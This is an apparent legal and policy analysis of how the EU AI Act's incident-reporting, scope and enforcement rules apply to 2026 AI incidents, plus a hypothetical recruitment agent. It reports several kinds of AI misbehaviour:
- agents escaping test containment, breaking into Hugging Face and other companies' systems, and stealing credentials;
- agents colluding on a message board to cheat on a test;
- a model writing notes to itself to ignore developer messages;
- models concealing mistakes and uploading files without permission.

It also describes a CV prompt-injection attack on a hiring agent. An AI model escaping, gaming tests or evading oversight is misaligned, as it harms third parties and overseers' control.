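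- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the incident happens. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means taking steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

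If the agents had seriously damaged the wiki and OpenAI had learned of its model's involvement on 10 August, it would have had to send an initial report by 25 August and an update by 22 September. If it had resolved the incident on 1 October, the final report would have been due by 30 November. The initial report would have been due almost two weeks before the Commission confirmed, on 7 September, that it had a report.

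The five-day category is odd because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list, and the Code says the Act's definitions prevail over its own terms. A company could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes the Article lists, although the Code's drafters clearly expected companies to report serious breaches. The argument may not matter for the wiki, because the agents were posting on a site that anyone can edit, so any breach would have to be of OpenAI's own controls.

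### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template's fields match the nine items in the Code, which the law firm network act legal sets out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's report is not public, so the right-hand column below shows only what a report on the wiki could contain.

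| Field | Possible content for the wiki |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or estimates | 24 May to late June 2026, with the earlier test edits |
| 2. Harm and victims | Unclear; perhaps the moderators' lost time |
| 3. Chain of events | How a test led to posts on an outside site |
| 4. Model involved | The model or models running the agents |
| 5. Evidence of the model's involvement | The wiki's edit history, server logs and OpenAI's own records |
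| 6. The company's response | Changes to test environments and monitoring; help with the clean-up |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Perhaps a warning to other developers |
| 8. Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Why the agents looked for outside help, and why controls did not stop them |
| 9. Related patterns found in monitoring, including near misses | Similar posts on other sites |

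The initial report must cover the first seven fields. A company that lacks some information can say so and add it later. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. Filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report doubtful cases. As act legal points out, the template lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

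For the wiki case, all nine fields except the second would be fairly easy to fill in. The second would be harder because the template is written for incidents that have harmed somebody. The sixth seems to matter most to the Commission. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. Nobody has said publicly which duty OpenAI was fulfilling when it filed, so it may have filed as a precaution.

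### Misbehaviour that harms nobody

The Code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses appear only in the ninth field of the template, as background to an incident that did cause harm. A near miss on its own does not require a report, so it has no deadline.

This is a weakness because harmless misbehaviour can be a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan notes that those agents had also set up a message board on one of OpenAI's services to coordinate cheating on a test. A report on the wiki in June might have given the AI Office a few weeks' notice of the pattern, though it is impossible to know whether the Office would have acted on it.

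The Code offers another route, because it requires companies to update a model report when events undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. The Code's list of risk sources includes misalignment, "colluding" with other AI systems and the ability to evade human oversight, and the agents on the wiki arguably showed all three. But the company itself judges whether its case still holds, and it only has to make the update within a reasonable time. A fixed period of five business days begins only once the company has approved the update.

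A good argument against requiring a report on every near miss is that the AI Office, with its small staff, could receive far more reports than it could read, because models under test often cheat, ignore instructions and look for shortcuts. Companies might also investigate less if every odd result led to paperwork. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals for reporting systems have conflicting goals and design choices. A system for punishing companies, for instance, needs fewer and better-documented reports than one for spotting patterns.

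The reporting threshold could depend on where an agent acts instead of how much harm it does. The rules could require companies to report each time an agent under test acts on someone else's computer system without permission, and to summarise everything else periodically. That would have covered the wiki incident without requiring a separate report every time a model cheats on a test inside the company's own network. It would also be easier to apply, because a company can usually establish that its agent posted on an outside site before it knows whether the posts did serious harm.

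### If the company does not notice

A reporting deadline that starts with awareness doesn't begin to run until the company learns of the incident. Stanciuc writes that nobody noticed the wiki posts until late August, but the same article describes volunteer moderators deleting them in June. The moderators saw the problem at once but had no obvious reason to tell OpenAI or a regulator in Brussels.

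The Code covers some of this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it requires companies to check outside sources, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties clear ways to report incidents. The Code also mentions police reports and social media, and people can report to the AI Office directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, lists automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press as ways of detecting incidents.

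These measures are sensible, but they did not work quickly here. Some of the agents signed their posts with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", so even a periodic web search for the company's name might have found them. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified several more sites after the first report, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding others.

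The awareness rule also discourages monitoring, because a company that monitors its agents less will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. Article 55 partly corrects for this by requiring companies to keep track of serious incidents, so inadequate monitoring could itself be a breach. But the AI Office would have to prove that the monitoring was inadequate, probably after outsiders had found an incident. And if Reuters is right that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, better monitoring would have solved only part of the problem, because the rest was a decision about whom to tell. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, but it treated the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared.

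### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised rules on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, which place it on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

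The framework goes further than EU law in two respects. First, it covers misbehaviour that has harmed nobody, and OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. Second, OpenAI's reports are public, whereas reports under Article 55 go to the authorities.

However, the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline, is generally for complex cases involving third parties. A repeat of the wiki episode could easily fall into this track, although OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete. Security and legal obligations can delay the details further. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and it does not bind other developers. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulations.

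OpenAI released six incident reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote working summaries for itself that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In others, models tried to conceal mistakes during training, or uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. Few of these would clearly be serious incidents under the AI Act, so OpenAI has already made public, through the framework, several cases that might never have come to light under EU law.

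OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case.

### What the Commission has done since

The Brussels Times headline *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) overstates what Regnier said. On 7 September, he said that the Commission was taking the matter very seriously, monitoring it closely and staying in close contact with OpenAI, but he did not announce formal proceedings. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that four days later he said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

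Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had then sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. They concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's models gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations, not the wiki.

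The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings over the break-ins could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has not announced any enforcement step over the wiki.

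## The Hugging Face breach: does the AI Act cover a model still being tested?

The break-ins that prompted the AI Office's questions did more harm than the posts on DseWiki, but the AI Act may not cover them. In each case a company was testing its models, and the Act exempts much testing before release. Whether it applies has to be settled before any question of deadlines or serious incidents.

### What OpenAI's models did

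OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

An internal research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1) did most of the damage. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol had evidently already reached customers, since OpenAI's July statement contrasted it with "an even more capable pre-release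 model".

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI partly blames tasks that the agents could not solve but kept trying to. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in came from those 198.

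OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' actions were. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models four days later.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

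OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they did not need to break out of the test environments.

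Each case involved a different model: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, and a general-purpose research model that Anthropic used internally. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it. The research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test.

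In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. This matters for the AI Act because a model that disregards such evidence may present a risk of loss of control, in addition to the security problem of a faulty test environment, which a company can repair. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess.

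### The argument that the Act does not apply

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. His argument has three premises:

1. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.
2. OpenAI had not released the main model, and it was testing the model internally.
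3. The duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) binds providers of models that are on the market.

If all three are correct, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office what IM1 had done. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have made the same objection to the AI Office's inquiry.

Other parts of the Act support this reading. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes research models and prototypes that have not been placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market. Making a model available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity" (definition reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), and OpenAI did not supply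 IM1 to anyone.

The exemption also has a sensible purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) describes it as giving companies some freedom to experiment, provided that the product complies by the time they sell it. But the exemption assumes that an experiment cannot hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

The second premise is also incomplete, because Sol took part in the breach and was already on sale. It is hard to see how an exemption for testing before release could cover a model that has already been released, even if the test itself is internal.

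### Testing in real-world conditions

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), last sentence). The servers of Hugging Face and of the organisations that Claude attacked were real.

However, Wernick and Meding explain that the term covers only testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. They discuss it for high-risk systems, whose providers must draw up a testing plan or work within a scheme supervised by the authorities. The typical case would be a software firm that tries out its recruitment agent on real applicants before launch. OpenAI built a closed environment and its models got out of it, which looks more like a laboratory accident than a field trial.

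The argument fits Anthropic's cases a little better, since its test environments were connected to the internet from the start. But nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew this, and a company can hardly write a plan for a real-world test it does not know it is running. The argument best fits a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. But a British government body ran that test, so it is doubtful that Anthropic would be held responsible for it as the tester.

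Even if a court accepted that these were real-world tests, that would only remove the exemption. The AI Office would still have to show that Article 55 applied to the model.

### Risks from development

The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and reduce systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. The reference to development would have very little effect if the Act excluded everything before release.

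The Code of Practice takes the same approach. Pistillo cites its requirement that companies act throughout a model's life, including development before the model is placed on the market, and continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise during training, so at least one duty clearly begins before release.

This reply is convincing for a model that the company goes on to sell. Anthropic says that all four break-ins happened during its regular pre-release evaluations, and it has since released versions of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The AI Office can therefore ask how Anthropic assessed the risks of developing these models, and a full answer would include the break-ins. Anthropic also discovered the break-ins months after the earliest one, when it was probably already selling the models. The Code's reporting periods start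 when a company learns of its model's involvement, so it would be odd if they didn't apply to Anthropic just because the model was unreleased on the day of the attack.

The reply is much weaker for IM1. Pistillo separates a provider's duties before it releases a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model. Article 55(1)(b) helps establish those duties but does not settle whether IM1 is a covered model.

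### Internal use as market placement

Pistillo argues that recital 97 can extend the AI Act to some models that never reach a customer. AI companies often use their most capable models for their own work, building them into systems with tools and permissions to make them useful. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A laboratory whose engineers in the EU used an unreleased model as a coding agent could therefore have all the duties in Article 55.

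The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations. It then says that the definition should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before market placement, so both sides can cite the recital.

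Recitals are not binding, as Wernick and Meding note. Pistillo cites rulings in which the Court of Justice used a recital to interpret an unclear rule, but a recital cannot override an article.

Pistillo's argument from the Act's purpose is stronger. If the Act covered internal systems but not those built on GPAI models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and leave its most capable ones unregulated. He concedes that the drafters may have meant the rules for GPAI models to be a lighter version of the rules for systems.

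None of this does much to show that the Act covers IM1. OpenAI has described training and evaluating IM1, but not using it for the company's work. Even on Pistillo's reading, testing before a company puts a model to internal use is arguably exempt, and Apollo Research, where he works, reads Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, "either internal or external". The argument that the Act covers IM1 could succeed if OpenAI's staff had been using the model for ordinary tasks, though the AI Office would also have to establish a link to the EU.

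OpenAI calls IM1 a "research prototype", so it might then rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and a model that helps to build the next product would have a purpose beyond scientific research. Wernick and Meding find the line hard to draw inside large companies, whose research units do work much like that of universities.

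### When a model's life begins

The most promising reply for IM1 relies on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on GPAI models. Under these guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Anything the original developer later builds on that run, before or after market placement, belongs to the same model, as the law firm Orrick (2025) explains. The early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January was therefore, for the Commission's purposes, the same model as the Opus 4.6 that customers could buy.

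OpenAI says that it began reinforcement learning for IM1 and several other research models in May and June. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Developers of language models normally do this after pre-training, so IM1 must have started from a pre-trained model. If OpenAI had already used that pre-trained model for a product, IM1 was a later stage of a model on the market, and neither the exemption for testing before release nor the limit on Article 55 would apply. This reply fails if IM1 had its own pre-training run.

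OpenAI describes IM1 as "comparable in scale" to Sol, which is compatible with either possibility. The AI Office could find out by asking.

OpenAI could reasonably object that the guidelines are not binding, and that the Commission wrote this part mainly to tell companies when further training creates a new model with its own paperwork. It would be a considerable stretch to use it to argue that an experimental offshoot, which no customer ever used, is on the market because an earlier related model is.

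| Model | Position when it broke in | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IM1 | Internal research model, never meant for release | Doubtful. It depends on whether IM1 shares a pre-training run with a product, or was in internal use |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently on sale | Very likely |
| Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | In evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release | Probably, through the duty on development risks and the guidelines |
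| Anthropic's research model | Internal | Doubtful, for the same reasons as IM1 |

The Act is therefore weakest during testing, when the model was most dangerous. Küsters observes that this problem is structural, because companies by definition run their most demanding capability tests before release. The Code makes the problem worse because it calls for evaluators to test versions with few safeguards, and all of these break-ins happened in tests of that kind. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify in the Code or in guidance how companies should report incidents from such tests. He also points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. That seems a better approach than interpreting "placing on the market" broadly enough to include laboratory testing.

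Even where the Act applies, a company has to report a break-in only if it counts as a serious incident. The theft of credentials and private data is more likely to qualify than the unwanted wiki posts were. If the data included personal information about people in the EU, for example, the theft could breach fundamental-rights law. The US class action over the Hugging Face breach does not depend on any of these definitions.

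### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has had powers to enforce the rules on GPAI models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises most of them on its behalf. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) let the Commission escalate enforcement in steps.

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether IM1 shares a pre-training run with Sol. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from OpenAI, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the answer is insufficient, the Office can use Article 92 to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisers.

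Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling IM1 would achieve nothing, because it was never available to anyone and OpenAI has deactivated it. These measures would be a serious threat if the Commission concluded that OpenAI could not safely develop or contain the models it sells.

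The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that a company can also face a fine for ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model.

That last point could matter a good deal here, because the break-ins all happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. The underlying duties already applied to newer models. Even so, a company might well contest a fine for what its models did in July, but it would have much less room to contest one for a misleading answer in October.

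The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed procedure, which entered into force on 10 August. The procedure covers how companies must provide access, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks made them sound less serious than they were. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article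 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, described the requests in two speeches in October, Constantin reports. On 9 October, she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October, she said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, but she did not name any company. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

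The Commission has since confirmed part of the Euronews report about OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that the AI Office sent both companies requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result.

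The Commission probably sent at least two rounds of requests, which press reports tend to treat as one. The August letters went to many providers and covered general compliance. The later questions were specific to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission's outside experts helped write them after 9 October.

The request about every breach of containment does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, so the companies must either answer it in full or openly rely on Article 2(8). If they answered about IM1, they would not concede that the Act covers it, but they would give the AI Office the facts it needs to decide whether to argue that it does. The Office also has good reason to ask even if the Act does not cover IM1, because the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That access bears on whether the company adequately protects its models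 on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders investigate, but only after the harm was done. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its test records, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. Article 55 does not require either inquiry, and METR and Redwood Research cannot impose penalties.

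### The Scientific Panel

The experts who helped with the questions belong to the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 specialists. The European Commission announced their two-year appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than three can be nationals of the same country. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the chair, and the members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

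The panel's main formal power is to issue an alert about a systemic risk by simple majority. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model and request measures. One third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information to support the panel's work.

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about the loss-of-control incidents. It also discussed whether people can still monitor advanced models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. It met again on 23 November, when the AI Office briefed it on the Office's first enforcement actions. The Commission's accounts of the two meetings do not mention a formal alert. The Office did not need one to send its requests, so the panel has so far acted mainly as a source of expertise that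 the Office lacks.

### Staff, access and tips from outside

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees in late July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office had too few resources for its tasks. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but 36 people have to cover four kinds of catastrophic risk at every major developer. By comparison, Anthropic had to scan 481 million test records to be reasonably sure it had found all of its own break-ins, and used Claude to do much of the reading.

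The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Until August, they could only request access, but Article 92 now gives them a legal right to it, at least for models the Act covers.

Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog". The Office has opened some channels through which it could learn of incidents sooner. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the firms that build products on another company's model. A software firm that built a recruitment agent, for example, could use that channel to report a laboratory that withheld information about the underlying model.

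The whistleblower tool seems most useful for incidents during testing, which people outside the company usually cannot see. Some people at OpenAI knew in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A report to the AI Office then might have led it to question OpenAI, but it had no power to compel an answer until August. Whoever received the report would also have had to recognise its importance, which OpenAI's own managers did not.

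### Where the inquiry stands

The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by early December. If it does, it will have to choose which models the case should cover. A case about Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 could largely avoid the dispute over Article 2(8), because customers could buy all three. It would focus on whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of developing and testing those models. The Commission's August press release, copied by 1848 as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the rules as addressing risks from "AI acting outside human control", so the Commission evidently considers such risks within its remit. A case about IM1 would be more ambitious. OpenAI would almost certainly challenge it, and the Court of Justice would then have to decide whether a model that nobody outside the company could use was ever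 on the market.

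## A hiring agent: EU rules for systems built on frontier models

IM1 never reached a customer, but when a firm builds a product on a frontier model and sells it in the EU, the AI Act plainly applies. It is harder to work out which duties come with the product. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example expands what its recruitment agent does. The supermarket chain enters a vacancy for a warehouse manager. The agent searches professional networks and the chain's old files for suitable people, ranks them alongside the applicants, and writes to those near the top. The laboratory still owns the underlying model and keeps its own duties concerning the risks of agents.

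The European Commission's preliminary view is still that the existing rules for systems and models cover agents. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks, and it has invited bids for technical help in evaluating agents' safety and security. For now, the software firm's duties depend mostly on its agent's purpose and very little on how independently the agent works.

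### Uses that the Act bans

Article 5 bans some uses of AI whatever safeguards a company adds. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. The ban most relevant to hiring is on emotion recognition in the workplace. If the agent scored candidates' enthusiasm from their faces or voices in video interviews, the firm would almost certainly be breaking the law, because the Commission reads "workplace" broadly. Judging the tone of a cover letter is different because the ban concerns emotions inferred from biometric data. The Commission does not count the content of typed text as biometric, although it does count the way a person types.

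For agents, the Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. An agent that writes to candidates could break these bans, for instance by inventing deadlines to push long-term unemployed candidates into contracts that seriously harm them. This could happen even if nobody at the firm planned it, so the Commission says that providers may have to build in safeguards against prohibited behaviour that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

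### Why the agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and a use that is not on the list cannot be high-risk by this route. One area is employment, which includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats recruitment as starting when an employer looks for possible candidates, even before it opens a formal procedure. On that reading, the agent would be high-risk even if it only searched for candidates and never ranked them.

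The agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, and the Commission does not accept it as a reason to exclude a system from the category.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's judgement, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. An agent that ranks candidates does this, so it cannot use the exemption.

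The draft gives many examples from hiring:

| Task, if a firm sells it as a separate product | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Finding candidates online and drawing up a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk |
| Combining online activity and financial data into a risk score for each applicant | High-risk |
| Confirming a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
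| Sorting CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Proposing interview times | Exempt |
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt |

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system and enter the system in the EU database. A national authority can later disagree and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

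### Several agents, one system

If the software firm divided its product into a searching agent, a ranking agent and a third agent that writes emails and books interviews to avoid the high-risk category, the draft guidelines would still treat all three as parts of one high-risk system, even though the third might be exempt on its own. Linked systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the Commission expressly extends this to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

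Freshfields describes the exception to this as limited. A component qualifies only if it is genuinely separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A scheduler that offers everyone on a list the same choice of times would probably qualify. If it dropped anyone who failed to reply within a day, it would be helping to select candidates, which is the high-risk purpose. The draft is not quite consistent, because one passage keeps the exception for separable parts while another, read literally, denies it to every component of an agentic system.

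The guidelines are not final. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The law firm Arthur Cox considers the draft a useful early sign of how the Commission will approach supervision. The rule on linked agents seems likely to stay in the final text, because without it a firm could avoid the high-risk duties by rearranging its software.

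### What candidates must be told already

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission issued final guidelines two weeks earlier, in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, the guidelines require an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and the person on whose behalf it is acting. If it is unclear whether an agent will meet people, they require the provider to design it to identify itself by default wherever contact is reasonably likely.

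A message from the hiring agent should therefore make clear that an AI is writing for the supermarket chain. Signing it "Anna from Recruitment" would not meet this duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies if a recruiter reads, edits and sends each message, since the candidate is then arguably corresponding with a person.

The provider must also mark generated text so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Exceptions include standard editing such as spelling correction, but an agent that composes whole emails does much more than that.

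### Logs, oversight and security

The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and both the software firm and the supermarket chain must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log for this agent would include its search terms, the profiles it opened, the model version, each tool it called and each message it sent.

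Even a log like that would miss people the agent never found. If the agent looks only for candidates with unbroken careers, parents returning to work may never appear in its results, and the search terms may be the only evidence that they were excluded. Detailed logs can also conflict with data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Steptoe makes a similar point about agents' memory, which can build up profiles of people without their knowledge.

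Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Suppose the agent examines 3,000 profiles and shortlists 20. A recruiter can easily review the 20. Spending one minute on each of the other 2,980 would take about 50 hours, but checking a random 100 of them would take less than two hours and might well reveal a pattern in the agent's choices. The recruiter should also approve messages before they go out, because a rejection can't be taken back once the candidate has received it. The Commission acknowledges that a tool can heavily influence who advances even when a person formally reviews each file, as a caseworker does in its example of a background-check tool.

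Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. It is fairly easy to measure whether the agent reads dates and qualifications correctly, but a ranking of candidates has no correct answer to compare it with. The firm could measure how often the agent agrees with experienced recruiters, but a high score might only mean that the agent has copied their prejudices.

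The same article requires protection against people who try to manipulate the system. A candidate could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank her first. This is prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in ordinary material take over a model's behaviour. Hidden text that made the agent forward other candidates' CVs would be much worse. Developers have no complete defence, so the firm would do better to limit what the agent can do after reading a CV than to rely on the model to detect every attack.

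### When the model changes underneath

Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data, suppliers and incidents. The laboratory is the most difficult supplier for this firm, because if it suddenly updates its model, the firm will be selling a slightly different agent from the one it tested.

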